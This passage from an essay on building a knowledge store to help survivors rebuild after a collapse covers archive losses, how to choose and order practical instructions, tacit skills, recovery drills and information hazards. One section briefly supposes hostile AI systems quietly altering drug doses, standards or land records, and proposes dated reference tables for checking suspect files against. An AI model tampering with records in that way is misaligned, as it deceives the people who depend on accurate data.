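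The rescue also depended on the centre's scientists, who had escaped, knew how to grow each crop, and had land and money in two other countries. A vault sample is only a few hundred seeds, too few to feed anyone until growers have multiplied them over several seasons. People who use a recovery store may not have the scientists' knowledge.

### The cases nobody recorded

These cases are poor evidence of which causes are most common, because some kinds of loss are recorded better than others. A fire has a date, witnesses and usually an official inquiry, whereas a gradual decline like the one Bagnall suggests may leave no documents at all. Other losses go unreported because they are embarrassing. Baker and colleagues mention rumours that administrators' mistakes had destroyed data in every copy at some large, professionally run repositories, whose owners would not report the losses publicly.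 Kyoto University and its supplier were unusually open about their data loss. When a small archive loses its catalogue along with its contents, there may be no one left who knows what it held.

Four of the cases above, in St Louis, Daejeon, Cologne and at the Internet Archive, began suddenly and in front of many witnesses, which makes such losses more likely to be recorded. A designer who set priorities by counting recorded cases would spend too much on fire doors and too little on making sure that someone is still checking the shelves in thirty years. Neglect, lost context and lapsed funding deserve more weight than their share of the record, though nobody has figures to show how much more.

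The requirements below follow from the cases, and from Baker's examples where no larger case fits.

| Cause of loss | Where it appeared | Requirement for the store |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale disaster | St Louis, Daejeon, Cologne | Keep copies too far apart for one event to reach; divide each building with fire barriers; let outsiders inspect it, and survey the surroundings again whenever they change |
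| Human error | Kyoto, Daejeon | Give no single person or program the power to delete every copy; keep replaced and deleted versions for a time; try out changes on a spare copy |
| Component faults | The New York data centre's twin | Make at least one copy usable without staff, mains power or an outside company |
| Media faults | Papyrus in damp air, CD-ROMs | Inspect a sample of every copy on a fixed schedule, and distrust advertised lifetimes |
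| Obsolete hardware | BBC Domesday discs | Never depend on one kind of reading machine |
| Obsolete formats | Camera makers' photo formats | Use only formats with a published description, and store the description with the text |
| Loss of context | The unlabelled lab tapes, the unindexed St Louis files | Label every item, and put a full index in every copy and at another site |
| Attack | Internet Archive, altered government websites | Keep one copy that no network and no lone insider can reach, and compare the others with it |
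| Organisational failure | Aleppo, as an example of what works | Settle in advance who owns each copy, who may open it and who takes over if the owner disappears |
| Economic failure | Probably Alexandria | Keep at least one copy that can survive decades without a budget |

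## Choosing what the store should hold

Fire barriers, spare copies and inspections preserve texts, but survivors also need the right texts, in an order they can follow. Storage is now so cheap that a designer might keep everything instead of choosing. In late 2025 Kiwix, an organisation that packages websites for offline use, offered the whole English Wikipedia with pictures as a single 119-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp.

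Survivors would not have time to read all of Wikipedia. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, count about 7 million English articles and over 5 billion words, and estimate that one person would need about 38 years to read them. That works out to roughly 250 words a minute, day and night. Survivors would search instead, but searching helps only people who know what to look for. Someone could learn from an encyclopedia what penicillin is and who discovered it, and still not know how to make a clean flask. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dartnell called Wikipedia "an absolute mess of information" for this purpose.

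There is still a case for keeping a lot of material, since nobody can foresee which obscure fact will matter in fifty years. A large digital collection does no harm as long as people can use a short, ordered one without it.

### Instructions in working order

Bootstrapping knowledge is a set of instructions ordered so that each step needs only what earlier steps have provided, or what survivors already have. Dartnell's favourite example starts on a beach and ends with the cause of infectious disease. With the chemistry and optics filled in, it runs like this:

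1. Gather sand, seashells and soda ash. Soda ash is sodium carbonate, which people used to get by burning seaweed or salt-marsh plants, soaking the ashes and boiling off the water.
2. Melt them together into glass. Sand alone melts at about 1,700°C, too hot for a simple furnace. Soda ash lowers the melting point, and lime from the shells stops the finished glass from dissolving in water.
3. Make a lens. One easy way is to heat a thin thread of glass until its tip shrinks into a bead. A clear bead two millimetres across magnifies about 170 times.
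4. Fix the bead in a small hole in a metal plate, with the specimen almost touching one side and the eye close to the other. This is a microscope.
5. Look at pond water, spoiled broth and pus. A bacterium two thousandths of a millimetre long will appear as a speck a third of a millimetre long.
6. Test whether such creatures matter. Boil broth in two flasks, seal one, and see which spoils. Then compare how many patients fall ill when their attendants wash their hands and when they do not.

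Dartnell made the glass himself in a weekend, but in the interview he mentions the lens and the microscope only as things one could go on to make. Clear glass is harder to make than green, bubbly glass, so the untried steps may be the difficult ones.

He thinks the ancient Romans could have built a microscope if they had known how. But the Dutch draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in the 1670s, and doctors did not generally accept that germs cause disease until about two hundred years later. They had lacked the idea and the tests in the last step. A store should therefore put the idea and the advice to wash hands on its first pages, where they take up only a few lines. It should explain the microscope later so that readers can check what they have read, which survivors with reason to distrust old texts would value.

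Each step also has hidden prerequisites. A glassmaker needs a furnace, a heat-resistant clay pot, charcoal and bellows, so the instructions for making these have to come earlier. A planner can check the order by listing what each instruction requires and what it produces. If the requirements are circular, no order will work. Solar panels have this problem because they require silicon almost as pure as that in microchips, and Dartnell doubts that a society could make it without already having plenty of energy.

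A circular dependency can be avoided by using a simpler device that does the same job, or by salvage. Mirrors are easy to make and can concentrate sunlight to boil water for a steam engine. A windmill of medieval design can turn a generator if its builder knows about magnets and copper wire. Solar panels taken from roofs would work for years, so the store should explain how to wire them even though nobody could replace them.

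Dartnell wants each step to be small enough to manage but large enough that survivors would not soon have discovered it themselves. He also warns against assuming that anything sold for 99p must be easy to produce, a mistake he kept making. Such things are cheap only because a huge industry makes them.

### What earlier selectors chose

*The Knowledge* follows this order more closely than the other schemes below, but it had to fit into about 300 pages and entertain general readers. It covers mathematics in a single footnote and leaves out economics and leadership. Dartnell also admits that he made some things look easier than they would be.

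The Long Now Foundation's Manual for Civilization is a library of up to 3,500 printed books, a limit set by the shelf space at its San Francisco venue. The foundation's *What books would you want to restart civilization from scratch?* reports about 1,400 approved titles, 1,007 of them on the shelves. Invited guests and members nominated the books, and supporters then voted between two titles at a time, as the foundation's *Manual for Civilization Begins* explains. Once the shelves are full, a new book can enter only if voters remove another, according to Science Gallery Dublin's *Selections from the Manual for Civilization*. That rule is worth copying because it forces people to compare books. But only one of the four categories, Mechanics of Civilization, consists of practical manuals. The others are great works of culture, science fiction and long-term thinking. The foundation wanted the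 library to start a conversation, and there is no guide to which book a reader should open first.

Open Source Ecology's *Global Village Construction Set* focuses on machines rather than books. It is a plan for free blueprints of 50 machines that could support a small modern settlement, with 17 for manufacturing, 13 for farming and none for medicine. The list includes an industrial robot and a laser cutter, which need computer control, but the group expects to import advanced semiconductors in the early versions.

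Open Source Ecology builds and uses the machines it recommends. In 2012 it cut the time it takes to build its earth-brick press to one day, and in 2013 it used three of its machines to build a house. Testing this way is slow and expensive. Its set of machines was about one-third complete in 2018, ten years after the set was named. The group now budgets roughly $1 million per product and hopes to finish a first version by 2028.

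The Lifeboat Foundation's *InfoPreserver* is a digital collection, meant for printing, that sorts documents by what a community can already do. Level A0 covers staying alive, A1 a stable community, and A2 the point where people begin to make their own power and materials. A3 covers infrastructure that links settlements, A4 advanced industry and science, and A5 technology for societies that recover faster than expected. Editors file each document at the lowest level where it becomes useful, so germ theory, an advanced idea with a simple application, belongs near the bottom.

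In *InfoPreserver*, Smith reports a total of about 500 documents so far and suggests that local access to such knowledge could cut the main recovery from perhaps 200 years to 20. Smith gives no calculation for this tenfold speedup, and Rodriguez guessed that surviving knowledge would at most double the speed of recovery.

| Scheme | What it holds | What it leaves out | Reader it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
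| *The Knowledge* | One 300-page book on making things from scratch | Mathematics, government, economics | A literate adult who can fill the gaps by experiment |
| Manual for Civilization | Up to 3,500 printed books | Any order of use | A visitor with leisure to browse |
| Global Village Construction Set | Designs for 50 machines | Medicine, government, hand-tool versions of most machines | A workshop team with steel, electricity and computers |
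| InfoPreserver | About 500 documents at six levels | Audio, video, works of art and music | An English reader with a printed set or a working computer |

The Long Now Foundation includes Shakespeare and Plato, whereas the Lifeboat Foundation saves only the materials and techniques of culture and expects people to create their own. The Lifeboat choice seems better for a store with little room, because ordinary libraries hold thousands of copies of Shakespeare but few of a tested guide to making soap.

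### A procedure for selecting

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these schemes. Nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

1. List what people need: water, food, protection from disease, energy, materials, measurement and government. The Lifeboat Foundation uses ten headings on its wiki, including clothing and shelter, but neither measurement nor government is among them.
2. For each need, describe the simplest result that would be good enough, such as safe drinking water for fifty people.
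3. Trace that result back, one requirement at a time, until every item is something survivors would have.
4. Mark several places where a reader could start, since some groups will have a workshop and others only an axe.
5. Give most space to whatever many chains share. Smith, in *A Tetrahedral Model of Civilizational Recovery Dynamics for InfoPreserver*, names power, refrigeration, precise measurement and communications as capabilities that open up several fields at once.
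6. Add what no chain will produce: the scientific method, local maps, crop data and law.
7. Give the result to people who resemble the likely readers, watch where they get stuck, and revise it.

The table shows how the tracing might go. The entries are examples, and a nurse, farmer or engineer in each region would have to correct them.

| Need | Early result | What survivors must start with | Later result |
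|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Boiled or sand-filtered drinking water | Pot, fire, barrel, sand, gravel | Pumped and chlorinated town supply |
| Food | One harvest, with seed kept back | Seed that breeds true, hand tools, sowing dates | Crop rotation, fertiliser, machinery |
| Disease | Latrines, soap, handwashing | Wood ash, fat, clean water | Microscope, vaccines, antibiotics |
| Energy | Charcoal, water wheel | Wood, axe, a stream | Wheel driving a salvaged car alternator |
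| Materials | Forged tools | Scrap steel, charcoal, bellows | Lime, cement, glass, acids |
| Measurement | Shared units of length, weight and time | A ruler engraved on metal, water, string | Thermometers, balances, accurate machine tools |
| Government | Fair rations, written records, a way to settle disputes | Paper, people who can count, existing law | Courts, money, taxes |

One well-chosen item can replace several others. A single accurately engraved line can give survivors standards of length, weight and time, which let separate groups exchange parts and recipes. They can use it to make a box ten centimetres on each side, which holds almost exactly a kilogram of water, and a pendulum just under a metre long, which takes one second for each swing. Salvage reduces the number of steps needed to produce materials. Dartnell says that even badly corroded metal from a ruined skyscraper would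 serve as rich ore a thousand years later.

The scientific method can be taught in a few pages through farming. A farmer sows most of a field the old way and two small strips a new way, placing the strips far apart so that one patch of good soil cannot skew the comparison. At harvest the farmer weighs the crop from equal areas and writes down the result even if it is disappointing. This method also lets readers correct the store's advice where it does not suit their soil.

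Maps, crop data and law differ from place to place, so they belong in a separate local volume. The main text can then stay identical in every copy, which makes copies easy to compare. Maps should show wells, flood levels, soils, mines, pipes and sewers. Some material for local volumes already exists. *Waedeker* (Nugent, 2026) describes a tool that makes a compact offline Wikipedia for any region. A public server that NLUUG and Surfnet host in the Netherlands carries offline maps, textbooks and repair guides from Kiwix.

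For crops, readers need the names of local varieties, sowing dates, seed rates, usual yields and common diseases. Many farmers now plant hybrids and buy new seed each year. Wiblin was wrong to call hybrid seed sterile. Seed saved from most hybrids does grow, but the plants are uneven and usually yield less. A farmer who did not know this could lose the second harvest after a collapse. Dartnell recommends keeping warehouses of older varieties whose seed people can save, and the local volume should give their location.

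Legal records are most useful where officials survive. People will quarrel over land, water and inheritance, and statutes and land registers now exist largely as digital files. A printed copy of the main laws, the rules on emergency powers and the order of succession to public offices would let a district official act with some authority. Dartnell's doubt that survivors would follow a written guide to democracy is less of a concern if courts and councils are still meeting. Wiblin would add a few pages on how much money to issue, because a bad choice in the early years could cause hyperinflation or needless recessions.

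Copyright pushes the choice of sources toward older works. In the United States, books published before 1931 are free to copy, and a medical manual that old predates antibiotics. The Lifeboat Foundation accepts only files that are in the public domain or whose owners have given permission. A serious store would need a budget to license newer works or pay writers to produce new text.

### How the four cases change the list

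After a pandemic or war made worse by AI, readers might need the longest sequences of instructions, leading from an axe to an electric motor over several generations. The store should then include school primers and a full course in practical mathematics, which Dartnell regretted omitting. War survivors would also need to know how to recognise contaminated land and when it will be safe to farm, while pandemic survivors would need to know how the disease spreads and whether empty houses are dangerous.

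If an attack or a shutdown removed networks but left people alive, the most valuable pages would be manual operating procedures for power and water, which, unlike a textbook, name particular valves and switches. Most large power stations need electricity from outside before they can start. Operators recovering from a total blackout begin with a station that can start alone, often a hydroelectric one, use its output to start larger stations, and reconnect districts in small blocks so that demand never exceeds supply. They need the sequence on paper and a way to talk to each other that does not depend on those networks.

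A waterworks needs a binder with a map of its pipes, the normal pressure at each pump and a dosing table that a person can use without a computer. For example, a plant treating a million litres a day needs one kilogram of chlorine a day to add one milligram to every litre. Staff should check the binder whenever they alter the plant, and use it to run the plant for one shift a year. A sealed copy can't be kept up to date, so it should hold the principles, which stay true after the pumps are gone. Publishing a plant's weak points could also help an attacker.

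If people stopped hostile AI systems late, they would want a dated reference to check suspect files against. Tables would be more useful for this than instructions, because someone could change a drug dose, a material strength, or a number in a wiring standard or land record without making the sentence look wrong. The World Health Organization's list of essential medicines has roughly 500 entries, so a dose table for all of them would fit in one book. Some people already ask Kiwix for a version of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT, and it points them to a 95-gigabyte copy from May 2022, although it believes the current version is still largely free of AI-written text.

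If a society that depended on AI suddenly lost it, people would mainly lack practice, so the useful contents are graded exercises with answers, teachers' guides and the plant binders described above. Even good exercises have limits, because reading about a task does not by itself give anyone the skill to do it.

### A size budget

A page of English holds about 2,000 characters at one byte each, so a 300-page book takes 600,000 bytes. A thousand such books take 600 megabytes, which would fit on one CD-ROM. If each book is 2.5 centimetres thick, they fill 25 metres of shelf, or five or six ordinary bookcases. The collection has about 100 million words, so a person reading eight hours a day would need more than two years to finish it.

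That is still too much to hand to a hungry group, so the budget needs a smaller part that works alone:

| Part | Books | Plain text | Shelf | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | 1 | 0.6 megabytes | 2.5 cm | Questions that direct readers to the right starting point; the first weeks; an index |
| Core | 40 | 24 megabytes | 1 m | The main chains for all seven needs, the scientific method, the local volume |
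| Full store | 1,000 | 600 megabytes | 25 m | Later steps, textbooks, reference tables, plans |
| Text of English Wikipedia, if printed | About 50,000 | About 30 gigabytes | 1.25 km | Everything, in no working order |

The 119-gigabyte Wikipedia file is about 200 times the size of the thousand books. Kiwix's *Catalog* (2026) also offers a version without pictures, which it describes as about 75 per cent smaller, and one with only the opening of each article, about 95 per cent smaller. The reduction can be less than this: *Kiwix updated the English version of Wikipedia .ZIM files*, a forum post by GalacticStone (2025), lists the August 2025 file without pictures at 43 gigabytes, which is closer to 60 per cent smaller. Even the openings alone would take up about 6 gigabytes, ten times as much as the books. The real difference is greater, because Kiwix's files are compressed and the 600-megabyte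 figure for the books is their uncompressed size.

If each book had 100 line drawings of 50 kilobytes each, the drawings would add 5 gigabytes, eight times as much as the text. Many instructions are useless without pictures, and Kiwix concedes that its medical and repair collections would be more practical with full-size images. On paper, drawings take up pages, so a planner should count them within the 300 pages.

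The Lifeboat Foundation expects its complete collection to need about a terabyte. If scanned pages average half a megabyte, which is a reasonable guess, the collection would run to two million pages and fill nearly 170 metres of shelf. Many hosts could afford the disk, but very few would print everything. The foundation allows them to print selected parts, but if each host chooses separately, the same unpopular subjects may go missing everywhere. Requiring every host to print a fixed core would prevent this.

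### Who chooses, and in which languages

The writer Maria Popova found that a list of 76 books chosen for the Manual by Long Now's co-founder, Stewart Brand, had only one by a woman, one with a female co-author and one with a female editor. The Long Now Foundation then invited her to submit her own list. She found that correcting one imbalance exposed another, and concluded that no thirty-item list could ever be complete. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, two of the Manual's four categories were included partly because they interest the people choosing the books. Voting does not remove this kind of bias if the voters resemble the nominators.

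Selectors who have never grown cassava, delivered a baby or repaired a hand pump will probably leave out practical knowledge that people who do these things have. Rose, writing for the Long Now Foundation, called his own list of sources "extremely biased" towards English, the United States and Western culture. He also guessed that well over a billion people live largely outside the formal economy, and thought they would be more help after a collapse than a manual on restarting the internet. A selection committee could pay some of them to choose and test the pages on food, water and childbirth in their own regions, and could publish its reasons for each choice so that others can object.

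The way a collection is arranged can also introduce bias. The futurist Fabienne Goux-Baudiment worried that InfoPreserver might help reproduce the inequalities of the collapsed society. Smith replied that the levels were only a filing system, but agreed that folders reflect assumptions and that government and culture recur at every level. Putting government last, as an advanced subject, would imply that survivors don't need rules in the early stages of rebuilding.

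Wikipedia will not fill the gap in other languages. Seets and colleagues count 342 language editions, but the second-largest, in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has relatively few active users and owes its size to a computer program that wrote many of its articles. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but its edition ranks 25th in page views. The number of articles is therefore a poor guide to whether a farmer could find usable instructions. InfoPreserver's documents, by contrast, are in English, and Smith is still asking how a book could teach English to people who cannot read.

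Translating the core is a better use of the budget. The core's 40 books in 25 languages make 1,000 books, which fill 25 metres of shelf, the same as the full English store. Each site could keep the core in only the two or three languages spoken nearby, which would take up two or three metres, and use its remaining shelves for the larger collection in whichever language is available.

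## Recording skills that are hard to write down

Even a well-chosen, well-translated library leaves out tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have and pass on by practice but cannot fully write down. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, use the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but few could explain how, and children learn by practice rather than from written instructions.

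Skilled people with good equipment can also fail when they have only documents to work from. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that in 1971 had built, or were building, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from one. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

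In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave one reason for the failures. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the top electrode, but those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench. The connecting wire was then so long that its inductance (its tendency to resist sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working.

Builders could also waste effort on details that did not matter. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, and found the job impossible. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that sharing these simpler methods would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

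The study leaves open the possibility that fuller written instructions would have been enough. Collins notes that the early articles served mainly to claim the invention, and a scientist at the Canadian laboratory admitted that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Rival laboratories also withheld information. Once someone knows that the wire must be short, they can write that down in one sentence. Some apparently tacit knowledge is therefore only unrecorded, and a store's editors could add it if they knew it was missing. Other knowledge is harder to capture. According to Taber's review of Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins thinks some of it belongs to a society and not to any individual, so interviewing one expert would not be enough.

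### When experienced people leave

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that weapons skills would be lost if designers stopped work and trained no successors. The physics would survive in textbooks, but later designers would have to repeat something like the original invention. Soviet designers had a spy's detailed description of an American bomb and still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the first one. The comparison exaggerates the effect of missing skill, because the Soviet Union was also rebuilding after a devastating war. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw the loss of these skills as helpful for disarmament, but surgeons' and glassmakers' skills could disappear in the same way.

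The United States had trouble resuming production of Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads. Its factories made Fogbank in the 1980s and later closed. In 2000 the government began planning to make it again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Officials had turned down an easier substitute because they had made Fogbank before and were confident they could do it again. In March 2007 they discovered problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million.

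Lost skill was only part of the cause. The agency also opened its new factory about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and the delay halved the time staff had to relearn the process. In its reply, in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denies that it ever lost the recipe but accepts that retirements made the work harder. By then it was producing Fogbank successfully, with help from national laboratories, industrial suppliers and a large budget, which survivors of a collapse would not have.

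### Could small groups forget how to do things?

After a collapse, skills might keep disappearing because too few people were left to pass them on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed how this could happen in a 2004 paper on Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of perhaps 4,000. Over the following millennia, Aboriginal Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and eating fish. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland.

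In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies fall short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Results also vary by an amount β, so a few learners surpass their teacher through luck or insight. The more learners there are, the more often this happens. In a group of N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

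−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which gives a critical group size of e^(α/β − 0.577). Maintaining the skill takes about 83 people if α is five times β, about 620 if it is seven times β, and about 4,550 if it is nine times β. These ratios are only illustrations, but they show why a small group might keep simple crafts and lose complicated ones. If a good recording cut typical copying errors from nine times β to seven times β, a group about a seventh of the size could keep the skill alive.

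Archaeologists have disputed both the model and the example. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for the way they lived. In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard, Richard Cosgrove and Wil Roebroeks argued that population size affects skill in such models only under implausible conditions, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence contradicts the predictions. The models assume, for example, that people learn from the best practitioner in the whole population, but people often learn from their parents. The critical sizes above are therefore not forecasts. Even if the critics are right and people mostly drop skills they no longer need, survivors are still in danger of losing skills. A town that spends thirty years without electricity has little reason to train electricians, however many people live there.

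### Skills lost before the catastrophe

Reliance on AI could start this process while society is still working normally. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, doctors worked with or without the system depending on the date.

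The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before and after the system arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

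Other changes may explain some of this. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the original unaided rate, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A loss of unaided skill cannot easily explain that result unless the AI helped little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the finding an early signal and adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

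Newer results are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp at least five millimetres across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. That final rate was not significantly different from the first after adjusting for differences between individual doctors. Some of these seven did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14, so the study could have missed a modest change.

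A Japanese study, described in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, followed doctors for three years and also found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI. The study covered a single centre, and its research team included developers of the AI system.

The Polish researchers tested doctors who were still switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian researchers tested doctors who no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, an operator who had used AI for a few months would probably recover with practice. But in all three studies doctors continued to handle the instrument and examine the bowel themselves. An operator replaced by AI ten years ago has had no such practice. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation,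 warns that trainees who rely on AI too early may never acquire the skills, which it calls "never-skilling". It recommends regular "AI-off" practice, much like running a waterworks by hand for one shift a year.

### Software that nobody understands

Software can depend on tacit knowledge even though the code contains every instruction. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described a team that took over another team's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The new team had the complete code, thorough documentation and advice from the original programmers, but it still proposed changes that would have ruined the design, and the original programmers had to correct them. Naur argued that a program depends on its programmers' understanding of it and dies when they disperse.

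If an AI system wrote a control program and nobody studied it, no person ever understood it. After losing the AI, survivors could run the program until someone replaced a pump or a sensor, and then nobody would know how to change it safely. This extrapolates from Naur's example, though a patient programmer could probably figure out a small program.

A store can prepare to replace a program by keeping a plain description of what the program should do, a set of inputs with the correct outputs, and the procedure for doing the job by hand. A programmer could then write a simpler replacement and check it against the examples. Owners could also refuse to install any critical program until a named employee had explained it to a colleague and changed it successfully.

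### Ways to record a skill

Film shows speed, grip and posture, which are hard to describe. It should include a beginner making mistakes and an expert correcting them, because the corrections show what experts forget to mention. Since film needs a working player, the store should also include printed drawings made from the key frames, showing the hands from the worker's viewpoint. Film can still miss crucial details. Collins found that visitors who looked closely at a working laser could overlook such details because its owners did not know which ones were crucial.

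Jigs (devices that hold the work or guide the tool) and sample parts can make up for some missing understanding. A ready-made frame holding the capacitor in position would have solved the wiring problem for people who had never heard of inductance, and one sample electrode would have shown how rough the shape could be. Store-keepers could include a cut-open weld, a bolt with a matching gauge, or a strip of steel showing the colours that appear at different tempering temperatures. They should label faulty samples clearly so that nobody copies them.

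Exercises with known results let people check their work without a teacher. For example, heating limestone to about 900°C drives off carbon dioxide and leaves quicklime, an ingredient in mortar. A kilogram of pure, dry limestone leaves 560 grams of quicklime. If the cooled stones weigh 700 grams, the fire was too cool or didn't burn long enough, or the stones were too big.

Living communities can preserve what the other methods miss, because a teacher can watch a learner and respond. Japanese carpenters rebuild the Ise shrine every twenty years, so each generation can learn from the last, although wars once interrupted the cycle for more than a century. At Guédelon in France, craftspeople have been building a castle with medieval methods since 1997. Communities like these are expensive, and a pandemic could kill them too. GAO reported that during the Fogbank delay, the United States spent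 $24 million in one year keeping an idle assembly plant on standby, including maintaining its technicians' skills. A store could afford to support only a few crafts, so it should choose those that many others depend on and that are hardest to learn from a page.

### Testing the instructions with a recovery drill

In a recovery drill, people try to build something using only the stored instructions. The Future Fund, a grant-maker that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, had said it would be "especially keen" to support drills, according to 80,000 Hours. Nobody appears to have run a full drill.

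The British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to copy a cheap electric toaster from raw materials. His first attempt at smelting iron, guided by a sixteenth-century book, produced metal too brittle to use, so he finished the smelting in a microwave oven. The toaster took nine months, cost almost £1,200 and worked for a few seconds on mains electricity. Survivors might do worse, because Thwaites could consult living experts.

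A first drill should be cheap enough to repeat many times. Burning limestone to make lime would be a good choice because builders, glassmakers and soap-makers all use lime. The details below are a proposal.

- Participants: four teams in each round, each of four adults who can read but have no experience of kilns, masonry or chemistry. An experienced lime-burner watches each team and steps in only to prevent injury, since quicklime can burn skin and eyes.
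- Tools: the printed instructions, an axe, shovels, buckets, a hammer, a simple balance, clay, firewood and limestone of known purity. Teams wear goggles and gloves. They have seven days and no phones.
- Measure of success: one kilogram of dry limestone, weighed before burning, comes out at no more than 600 grams with no pieces missing. This means that at least nine-tenths of it has turned to lime. A lump must also heat up and crumble when the team adds water.
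- Rule for revising the text: the observer records where each team stops, guesses or makes a mistake. The editors must change any passage that makes a team fail or that confuses two teams, and add any useful trick that a team discovers. New teams then test the revised text. The editors stop when all the teams in two consecutive rounds succeed with the same wording.

Eight successes in a row would still be modest evidence, since instructions that worked for only 69 per cent of teams would produce that result about one time in twenty. Editors should also repeat the drill in each language, because a translator can lose details.

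If teams still fail at the same step after three revisions, the editors should stop rewriting the instructions and add a sample, a jig or a film. If that does not work either, the step probably needs a teacher, and the store should tell readers where people still practise the craft.

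## Deciding what to leave out and whether to include AI models

Instructions that pass a recovery drill will work for anyone, including people who want to hurt their neighbours. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information, or the prospect of spreading it, will cause harm or help someone cause it. A wrongly recorded drug dose is also dangerous, but the definition excludes it because it is false.

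A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which someone points to a potent option that was already public, so an enemy no longer has to search for it. Editors of a recovery store should watch for this hazard in particular, because choosing a thousand books from millions shows every reader what works.

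### Could a store lead to the same catastrophe again?

The strongest case for leaving things out comes from a comment on *Resilient ways to archive valuable technical / cultural / ecological information*, a funding idea written for FTX's grant-makers. The commenter argued that people are more likely than nature to cause a collapse, and that they would do it with technology. An archive holding an unbiased sample of today's knowledge, or even the knowledge we think most important, might therefore lead its readers into the same catastrophe. A very durable archive might do this to every later civilisation. The commenter suggested, for example, keeping instructions for thorium reactors but not uranium ones, and leaving out poetry that glorifies war.

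For AI, the argument applies mainly to very large collections. The thousand-book store has no room for chip-making, and survivors starting with hand tools would be generations away from needing it. A full copy of Wikipedia explains how neural networks learn, but there are also copies on many hard drives outside any store.

Omission may achieve little even for technologies that need less industry. Other libraries would survive, and survivors would remember that the technology existed. The store would also teach the scientific method and germ theory, and the knowledge that protects infants from disease is also a starting point for biological weapons. Still, leaving out information about a technology can delay its redevelopment. Soviet designers would presumably have needed longer to copy the American bomb without a spy's description. So omission makes much more sense for data that took great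 effort to produce than for ideas.

Ignorance is also dangerous. People who have never heard of engineered pathogens will not know why they should leave a laboratory freezer shut, and people who don't know why someone cut the cables to a datacentre may reconnect them. Bostrom thinks ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that the best response to a hazard posed by knowledge is often to do nothing.

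Choosing what to preserve also gives editors power over strangers who cannot object. Personal preferences can easily enter the selection, as in the reader's list, which includes a preferred way of running cryptocurrencies. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Even well-meaning editors can misjudge what later people will want. In an example from the funding idea, Sumerians treated clay records of market transactions as disposable, but historians now prize them.

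Lewis Dartnell considered leaving gunpowder out of *The Knowledge*. He told 80,000 Hours that he changed his mind because people also need it for quarrying, mining and digging canals, and that a real handbook should leave nothing out and let its readers decide. Gunpowder is an easy case because the recipe is centuries old and survivors would have a peaceful use for it. But the sequence of a lethal virus would be useless to people without a laboratory, so a handbook shouldn't include everything.

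### Three rules for hazardous material

Editors could exclude hazardous material, describe the danger without explaining the method, or put the material in a form that only an advanced society could read.

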